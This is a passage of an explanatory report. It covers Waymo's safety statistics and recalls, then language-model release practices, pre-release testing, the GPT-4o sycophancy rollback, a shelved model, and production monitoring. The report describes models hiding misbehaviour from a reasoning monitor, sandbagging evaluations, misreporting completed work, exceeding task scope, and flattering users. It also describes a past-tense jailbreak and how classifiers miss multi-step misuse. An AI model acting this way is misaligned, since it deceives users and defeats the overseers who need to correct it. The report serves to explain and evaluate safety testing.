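By March 2026 the total had passed 220 million miles, with 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, according to Waymo. The company's latest figures, which cover more than 270 million miles to June 2026, show 95% fewer serious-injury crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* includes the same reductions.

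### How certain the figures are

The most impressive percentage is based on very few crashes. Waymo estimated that, through March 2026, it had 47 fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94%. This implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. A standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so if the human figure of 50 is exactly right, the true reduction is between about 82% and 99%. Even the lower end is a large improvement, but the human figure is also an estimate, so the full uncertainty is somewhat wider.

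Waymo's estimated safety advantage in each city depends heavily on the human benchmark. To December 2025, its injury-crash rates were fairly similar in San Francisco (0.77 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.90), but they were 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 64% below it in Los Angeles. Most of that gap comes from the benchmarks, which were 7.47 in San Francisco and 2.50 in Los Angeles. San Francisco's streets may really be three times as dangerous for human drivers, or the two cities' police may record minor injuries differently.

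The difference between Waymo and the human benchmark also depends on the type of crash. At junctions, Waymo had 10 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with 262 predicted by the benchmark. For rear-end collisions, the figures were 57 and 102. A driverless car has less control over whether another driver hits it from behind than over whether it runs a red light.

Deaths remain the largest gap in the comparison. At the 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet that had driven that far without a death would still be just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Waymo's count is not zero, because its method includes crashes such as one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo and killed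 a person in another car. Even one death makes the required distance much longer.

Waymo therefore combines deaths with serious injuries. A car that prevents most serious injuries will probably prevent many deaths too, but the percentage reduction could differ. Many fatal crashes happen at high speed, and the benchmark leaves out freeways. The three expected deaths are also only a rough estimate for human drivers on Waymo's streets, because the national death rate includes rural roads and motorcycles.

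### Who should check the results

Critics say the data is limited in scope. Quartz, summarising reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance and that the data includes few severe crashes. Critics also want more independent evaluations, because most of the data comes from Waymo or from studies it took part in.

Waymo compares its cars on mapped roads with human drivers in the same counties and on similar roads, which makes the comparison fair for those places. The results do not support claims about snowy rural roads or a city where Waymo has just arrived. Waymo excluded Atlanta from its December 2025 results because it had driven too few miles there. By March 2026 it had driven 5.4 million miles in the city, enough to show a clear reduction in injury crashes. But human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 serious-injury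 crashes over that distance, so Waymo's record of none is very weak evidence by itself of a reduction in those crashes.

Waymo publishes the identification numbers of the federal crash reports it uses, so other researchers can check how it classified each one. Some of its studies have passed peer review, and it has worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transport institute, told Waymo that it now has enough miles for direct comparisons and that similar results across cities strengthen its conclusions. These are good reasons to trust the general finding, but outsiders still depend on Waymo for the number of miles, and Waymo chose which outcomes and adjustments to put first.

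The result also depends on which human drivers are in the benchmark. The benchmark includes drunk, tired and speeding drivers, as well as people in old cars without modern safety equipment. This is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries a city would avoid if Waymo replaced average driving. It would overstate Waymo's advantage over a sober professional in a new car, which may be closer to the choice some taxi passengers face.

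### School buses: a failure after the fix

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and this feature had caused no such problem until the release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. Engineers had altered the behaviour of one part of the system by changing another, as had happened with Google's machine-learning systems a decade earlier.

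Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the company released the software widely. Engineers found the cause in October after noticing that violations were increasing. On 30 October, the company's safety committee decided to issue a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The formal recall followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

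NHTSA had opened its own investigation on 17 October, prompted by media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In early December it asked Waymo for information about other incidents (NHTSA, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). By then the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported five more violations in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district wanted the cars to stay away from schools when pupils were arriving or leaving. Waymo declined, and said its updated cars did better than human drivers in these situations.

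Eleven months later, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall worked. NHTSA's filing gives the opening date as 6 November 2026, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations NHTSA had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools had documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March.

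The fix may still have had an effect even if most of the violations came after it, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose there were 100 violations, 40 in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 60 in the 50 weeks after it. The weekly rate would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.2. But if all 60 happened by the end of March, in the first 19 weeks, the rate for those weeks would have been 3.2, a much smaller improvement. Investigators need the date of each violation and the number of stopped buses that the cars met. Citations alone are a poor substitute, because a police officer has to see the violation or a camera has to record it, and schools close for the summer.

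Waymo's cars kept passing stopped buses after the company had reported that every vehicle had the fix. Waymo had tested the fix before releasing it, so the tests must have missed some situations the cars later met.

NHTSA is also investigating a crash near a school in Santa Monica. According to the agency, a Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. The crash differed from the bus violations, but it shows why regulators did not wait for a bus violation to injure someone.

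### Closed freeway lanes

On freeways, Waymo's cars repeatedly entered lanes that road crews had closed. Again the company found the problem, changed its software and returned to service, and again the problem came back. These are the main events of 2026:

| Date | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in Phoenix of cars passing ramp-closure signs and entering planned roadworks | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars responded to closures |
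| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo updated all its driverless cars and began to resume freeway service on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven cases of cars entering closed lanes | Waymo investigated |
| 11 November | | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
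| 19 November | | Waymo filed two more recalls |

The account of events up to June comes from the report on the first freeway recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed on 2 July for 3,871 vehicles. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone. At other times it gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard and steered into the closed lane. The update improved recognition, changed how the software weighed hazards and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help.

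The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced the change six days later. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective action, as Paoletto reports. Waymo noted that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame, but it paused driverless freeway rides in every state.

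One of the two recalls that followed concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871, but that number is in the July filing and may have been carried over from it. Waymo had already updated its software for police hand signals. It had no permanent remedy for closed lanes by the end of November and was keeping the cars off freeways.

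Waymo took a similar temporary measure in May, when it recalled cars that might slow down for deep water on faster roads but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Narrowing the operational design domain is often the safest response to a fault that engineers don't yet know how to fix. It works only if the company can tell in advance where the dangerous conditions will be, and flooded roads are harder to identify in advance than freeways.

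### Why the average did not reveal these failures

None of the bus violations or closed-lane incidents described in the recall filings caused a collision, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash rate. Even if they had, the effect would have been hard to see. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, or 208 million a year. At its injury-crash rate to December 2025, it would have about 148 injury crashes a year, compared with about 811 for human drivers over the same distance. If a software fault injured one more person every month, Waymo's total would rise to 160, which is 80% below the human figure instead of 82%. A regulator watching only the average would probably miss a fault that was injuring a road worker or a child every month.

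Faults in a driverless fleet also tend to occur together. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will often read it correctly. Waymo's cars run the same software, so seven of them made the same mistake in one day. A software update can correct thousands of cars within days, but it can also spread a new fault just as quickly. The school-bus fault began with an update, after Waymo's cars had already driven many millions of miles.

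To find such faults, a company has to count failures per encounter as well as crashes per mile. For school buses, this means dividing illegal passes by the number of stopped buses the cars met, and comparing the result with the rate for human drivers in the same area. Before deciding on the December recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses illegally. The company has not included such rates in its main public comparison, although they would have helped outsiders judge its claim that the updated cars did better than people.

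Waymo's published benchmark covers only surface streets, so the 95% reduction does not show whether its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways. This weakens the argument that a freeway ban may lead to more deaths if it sends passengers back to human drivers. The DMV wants Waymo to prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they return to freeways. It has set no date for a decision, and in the meantime Waymo is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, according to Potter.

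## Language models: staged release and testing before release, 2019 to 2026

The companies that make language models have mostly decided for themselves when to release a model and to whom. An early example came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest version.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions of GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse, according to its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It chose a staged release, widening access in steps and deciding on each step after seeing the results of the last. It first published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion, the full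 model, in November.

Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and studied possible harms with outside partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim of staged release as buying time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. By the time it published the largest version, OpenAI had found "minimal evidence of misuse" and learned more about useful applications, such as help with writing and programming.

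The lack of known misuse was weak evidence that the larger versions were safe. Because OpenAI had published the weights of each version, it would learn of misuse only if the results appeared in public. A few months without known misuse of a small model also revealed little about the risks of a larger one that wrote more convincingly. Staged release let OpenAI stop before publishing the next size, but it could not withdraw a size it had already published.

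Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that many academic researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The argument over whether OpenAI was too cautious resumed six years later, when the company gave its own assessment of the episode.

### Keeping the model on the company's servers

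When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and offered access through an API. A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's servers and received the model's reply. OpenAI could therefore log how customers used the model, review what they were building and cut off anyone who broke its rules. It could also replace a faulty version for all customers at once. OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list until November 2021.

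This arrangement gave the company much more control than it had over GPT-2, but outside researchers could not examine the model itself and needed OpenAI's permission to use it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommended independent audits during staged releases, but noted that auditors might fear losing their early access if they published unflattering results. The paper proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets access, so that the developer could not reward friendly testers.

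The developer also loses control if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers first and planned to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). That left far too little time for serious research on the model's social effects, which by the paper's estimate takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

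OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview", partly to learn from users' feedback. Anyone who opened an account could use it, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January. OpenAI could still change or withdraw the model, but it had little time to study a small group of users before the group became very large.

### Bing's long conversations

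Microsoft began more cautiously when it added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. The chatbot used an early version of GPT-4, and Microsoft gradually gave access to people on a waiting list. Within days, users were posting conversations in which it had insulted or threatened them. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist, talked to the chatbot for two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

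Microsoft said on 15 February that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or adopt a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft had designed it to help people search the web and had not fully expected them to chat with it for entertainment. On 17 February the company limited conversations to five questions and answers, then raised the limit in steps. Like Waymo when it took its cars off freeways, Microsoft avoided the conditions in which its system failed while engineers worked on the fault.

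Testers could easily have missed the problem by sampling typical use. Microsoft found that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If testers had picked 100 conversations at random from such traffic, the chance that none of them was that long would have been

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

Even a sample with one or two long conversations might not have included a disturbing one. Users' ratings were little help either, because most people asked short questions and liked the answers.

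Microsoft argued that it could improve such a new kind of product only by letting people use it. The limited preview did expose the fault within days, before most of the public had access. Microsoft needed real users to discover that people wanted to talk to a search engine about its feelings. But testers could easily have held two-hour conversations before the launch to find out what happened in long exchanges.

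### The dispute over iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". It releases a system, studies how people use it, improves its safeguards and applies what it has learned to the next system. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company published in March 2025, argues for this approach on the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

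OpenAI now expects AGI to arrive through a series of gradual improvements. On this view, each system is similar enough to the next that developers can learn from its failures, and they should find those failures while the stakes are still fairly low. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt and let people benefit sooner. OpenAI therefore concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It used to expect a sudden jump, in which case experience with weak systems would be of limited use and the best preparation would be to treat even those systems with great caution.

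OpenAI's experience with its long-running model offers some support for this. The company built tests from failures it had seen in internal use, and found that improving the model's results on them also made the model behave more safely afterwards. Those tests would have been difficult to write without seeing the failures first.

Critics object that the people exposed to a failure did not decide to risk it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that the approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". Some of the people exposed never chose to use the product. When somebody uses an image generator to make fake intimate pictures, the victim suffers and the developer may pay nothing, so economists would expect the developer to spend too little on preventing such harm.

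Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases new versions often and changes little each time. A model that can do something its predecessor could not may fail in ways nobody has seen. OpenAI partly accepts this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

Some harms also cannot be undone. A company can roll back a chatbot, but it cannot withdraw a stolen password or a published set of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that people can more easily remove a model's safeguards when they have its weights. If publishing the weights turns out to be a mistake, the developer can apply what it learns only to later models.

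The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very powerful AI, makes an extreme version of this objection. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligent AI has a fair chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to prevent that, because nobody could learn from such a failure afterwards. It also objects to the idea that useful evidence about safety comes only from building and releasing systems. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the assumption that AI will remain a "mere tool" under human direction. If it does not, experience with obedient chatbots may be a poor guide to later systems.

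The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI presented its handling of GPT-2 as an example of outsized caution from a time when it expected a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected that account, saying the company had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each step, which was already iterative deployment. He argued that by making the caution look foolish, OpenAI was suggesting that people needed "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could delay a release.

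The 2019 report supports Brundage's account of the history. Its reasons for the delay were concerns about ordinary misuse, such as fake news and impersonation, which did not depend on any theory about AGI. Little misuse followed, but OpenAI had to decide before it knew that, so the outcome does not settle whether the delay was reasonable.

OpenAI says that it may keep riskier models in controlled settings, limit them to trusted users or release only their outputs, and OpenAI's *Our principles* says that iterative deployment is not its only safety strategy. Few of its critics claim that laboratory tests can find every failure. In practice, the two sides disagree about which failures a company can accept discovering in use. Learning from users works well for faults that show up often, do limited damage and disappear with a rollback, but for rare and irreversible failures the company has to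 rely on what it can learn before release.

### What developers test before release

Since 2023, the largest developers have written policies that make some tests a condition of release. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in 2023. Such policies usually contain "if-then" commitments, which require the company to add stated safeguards before going further if tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework of this kind in 2025.

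GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a recent example of how the tests are used together. The findings in this table come from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), and most compare Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Kind of test | What it is meant to find out | Finding for GPT-6 Astra | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether the model could help cause serious harm | It reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks | Better tools or prompts may reveal more ability |
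| Red teaming | Whether a determined attacker can get past the safeguards | It was much harder to trick than Sol | Results depend on the testers' skill, time and access |
| Behaviour tests | Whether the model behaves well when nobody is attacking it | It received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour | Testers must know which behaviour to look for |
| Tests of monitoring | Whether the developer would notice if the model misbehaved | It could sometimes avoid detection when told to | Following an instruction to hide differs from choosing to hide |

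Capability tests measure what a model can do, whether or not it normally would. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is at the Critical level for cyberattacks if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Success in such a test is strong evidence that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the testers may have used poor instructions or given the model too little time. Testers also need the model to attempt the dangerous task, so they may have to turn off its safeguards or work with a version that never had them.

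Because of these tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. OpenAI added protections, including stricter isolation of the model and monitoring of everything it did during internal use, and released it 27 days after the announcement. The test results led to more safeguards and a fairly short delay, which is how an if-then commitment is supposed to work. The public's safety therefore depended on safeguards that OpenAI had only recently strengthened.

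Red teamers might, for example, pretend that a request for malware is part of a novel. Such a trick is called a "jailbreak" if it gets past the model's refusals. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt to each reply. OpenAI used internal testers, external testers and automated attackers, and retried jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked. Bengio and colleagues warn that the choice of testers, their instructions, the number of attempts and the model's access to tools can all change the result. A better team may quickly find a jailbreak that another team missed.

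Behaviour tests check for faults that can appear without an attacker, such as lying about completed work, deleting files without permission or flattering the user. Developers often call them alignment tests, since they measure how closely the model follows its developers' and users' intentions. For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. It also tested the model in simulated web browsers and workplaces, where the model could make an unauthorised purchase or lose data without doing real damage. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) uses fixed tests to measure known risks, and adds monitoring and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model's alignment.

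OpenAI also checked whether it could still detect misbehaviour by Astra. Astra writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a separate monitor checks that text for signs of misbehaviour. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything that would reveal misbehaviour. When testers told it to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so undetected. OpenAI found that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall, but a developer has less reason to trust that kind of measured improvement if the model is also better at hiding misbehaviour.

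### How much outsiders can check

Outside testers can find faults that the developer missed and have less to gain from a favourable result. The developer still decides what testers may see and for how long. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI spent about six months on safety work and consulted more than 50 outside experts. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The group worked with early versions, could not give the model extra training for the task and did not test the final version.

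The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess some OpenAI models. Previously, they had been given several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Automated tests can now do in hours some of what people once did in weeks, so a shorter period does not always mean less testing, but it leaves people less time to notice and investigate anything odd.

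The access testers have to a model matters as much as the time they have to test it. If they can only send messages to the finished product, they cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter around it. They can learn much more about what a skilled attacker might get the model to do if they can also turn off the filters, read the model's reasoning and train it further.

OpenAI began a closer arrangement with outside assessors in November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which are to assess OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from a secure site at the company. The rules cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and when the assessors may publish. This should let outsiders check claims they previously had to accept, although OpenAI still chose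 the assessors. A neutral board of the kind proposed in 2021 would have taken that choice away from the company.

At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the tests, their results and the remaining risks. These cards can include unfavorable results, as Astra's did with the finding about its hidden reasoning. But the developer chooses which results to include, and publishes the card after it has already decided to release the model.

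The company normally makes that decision. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is no established way for anyone else to validate a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. They also note that a company that delays release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Some governments have since obtained early access to models, but a developer may still have to weigh good test results against a tester's concerns and a planned launch date.

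### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI faced that choice with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It had already made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The next one made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their own interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

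The update combined several changes, including better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. The score combines several measures, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. OpenAI added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

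A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, so the new measure was reasonable. But people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main measure, which had been keeping the flattery under control. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the score is

w × quality + (1 − w) × user approval

where w is the weight that the company gives to quality. A user shows the model a bad business plan, and it can reply candidly or with flattery:

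| Reply | Quality | User approval | Score when w = 0.7 | Score when w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

With the higher weight on quality, training favours the candid reply. With equal weights, it favours the flattering one, although neither reply has changed.

OpenAI then put the new version through its usual review. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to measure abilities such as mathematics, coding and conversation, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but the company had not made their work part of the release process.

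OpenAI also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. The test was only partly independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and judged the test by the same kind of rating, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and the test. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but would not have corrected this problem.

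The only warning came from expert testers at OpenAI, who spend time talking to each new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but nobody had told them to look for it this time. OpenAI gave more weight to several good measurements than to the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

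The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users soon noticed the change. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the model praised almost any idea they suggested, and there were widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI was also watching early use and its internal measures, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended.

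Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly without replacing the model. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. Most users therefore had the faulty version for three or four days.

The company responded quickly, within days, but many people had used the model by then. If the model had given seriously harmful encouragement to one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, it would have done so to 50,000 people. The company acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

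OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the release process.
- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B test looked good.
- It would give more weight to expert testers' impressions.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version and comment on it before release.
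- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The second change matters most because it covers the release decision as well as the tests. A sycophancy test would probably have caught this fault. But no test will exist for the next unexpected fault, and the warning may again come from someone who has talked to the model and can't quite explain what is wrong with it.

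### The release that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding agent. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways.

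The model was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. These faults are worse together, because a user who does not know what an agent has done cannot correct it.

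Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, which helps an agent finish long tasks but also makes it more likely to work around deliberate obstacles. OpenAI decided to concentrate on making later models safer, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The two episodes differ in several ways:

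| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What had improved | Users' ratings in the A/B test | Writing and long tasks |
| The warning | Some expert testers felt that something was off | Worse results on alignment tests, and researchers' concerns |
| Whether a formal test covered the fault | No | Yes |
| Decision | Release, then roll back | Do not release |
| Who met the fault | ChatGPT's users | Testers inside OpenAI |

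OpenAI had begun to treat behaviour as a reason to block a release, as it had promised in 2025. But it had much clearer evidence in 2026, so the decision does not show what the company would do if it again had a vague warning and excellent scores. It was also under more pressure to be careful. A week earlier it had paused the training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, entered government websites without authorisation. The heads of AI companies were due to meet the US president the day after the announcement.

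Shelving a model also prevents anyone from learning how it would have behaved in use, just as a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. OpenAI's tests may have prevented serious harm, or they may have exaggerated a fault that would rarely have mattered. Developers discover faults in the models they release, but they don't find out whether a model they held back would have been fine, so they cannot tell from experience alone whether their tests are too strict.

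### Three limits of testing before release

Bengio and colleagues describe three reasons for the "evaluation gap" between a model's test results and its behaviour in use.

The first is that many tests do not measure what they claim to. Benchmarks often use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by a shortcut. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the questions on a test with four options each, and guesses the rest. It will score

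0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%

Suppose a model can answer 60% of the questions on a four-option multiple-choice test without guessing. If the wording of the options lets it rule out two wrong answers on each remaining question, it will guess right half the time and its score will rise to 80%. That score overstates how well it will answer the same questions in real use, where users won't give it four options.

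Tests can also understate what a model can do. In experiments, some models have done worse in an evaluation than they could, which researchers call "sandbagging". This can hide a dangerous ability, whereas a shortcut makes a model look more able than it is. Bengio and colleagues add that many benchmarks rely on unpublished data and inconsistent procedures, so outsiders may be unable to tell which of these errors affects a result. The evidence of faults in the tests themselves is strong. The experiments on sandbagging show more clearly that models can do it than how often they do.

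The second limit is that even an accurate benchmark score may not predict how a model behaves with real users. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers further trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, confirming users' false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. However, their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

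This is much like the GPT-4o episode, in which a friendlier model passed the usual tests and then told people what they wanted to hear. The experiment is better evidence in one respect, because the researchers changed the tone on purpose and could compare the models before and after. OpenAI changed several things at once and could give only an early assessment of which ones mattered.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Some unsafe answers are unsurprising in that many interactions. They are a reason to delay or restrict a system only when researchers also know how often they occurred, how serious they were and what patients would have done without the system.

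The third limit is that testers cannot think of every way a model might fail. Researchers found, for example, that people could get around some models' safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A model that refused to explain how to make a weapon might explain how people used to make one. The models' developers had presumably tested many harmful requests, but not enough in the past tense.

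After someone reports such a trick, developers can add it to their tests and train the model to resist it, as OpenAI does with old jailbreaks. This makes known faults rarer but does not show how many unknown ones remain. It also creates a problem, because models that see many obvious tests in training may learn to recognise when they are being tested.

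## Monitoring chatbots and agents in use, 2024 to 2026

Once a language model is in use, its developer can search production traffic for failures that the tests missed. There is far too much traffic for people to read. At one conversation a minute, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to check a million.

Developers therefore have AI models do most of the reading and show people only a small share of the material. They usually combine several methods, because each examines a different amount of material. The most complete record of an agent's session is the trajectory, which contains everything the agent saw, reasoned and did.

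| Method | What it examines | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | One message or reply | Known kinds of harmful request | Harm spread over many messages |
| Summaries of many conversations | Patterns across thousands of users | New uses and coordinated abuse | Rare events |
| User reports | Whatever users choose to report | Unexpected faults that annoy people | Faults that users like or cannot see |
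| Trajectory monitor | An agent's whole session | Steps that are harmful only in combination | Misbehaviour that looks normal in the record |

### Classifiers and user reports

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories. It might estimate the probability that a user is asking for help with a weapon, and the developer decides how high the estimate must be before the system refuses to answer. A lower cut-off catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Most classifiers are small and fast enough to run before the user sees a reply, so they can prevent some harm instead of only recording it.

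A classifier that reads one message at a time can miss misuse that is spread across a conversation. A user might ask who works in a company's accounts department, then how its managers usually write emails, and then request a polite message asking an employee to change a supplier's bank details. Each request is ordinary office work, but together they suggest fraud.

Users can report problems that no classifier was built to find, as they did when GPT-4o began to flatter them. But their reports are a biased sample. If 2% of users who get a rude answer complain, and 0.1% of those who get a flattering one do, then 1,000 users in each group would send the developer 20 complaints about rudeness and one about flattery. Users who leave an agent to work alone may not know there is anything to report.

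### How Clio summarises conversations

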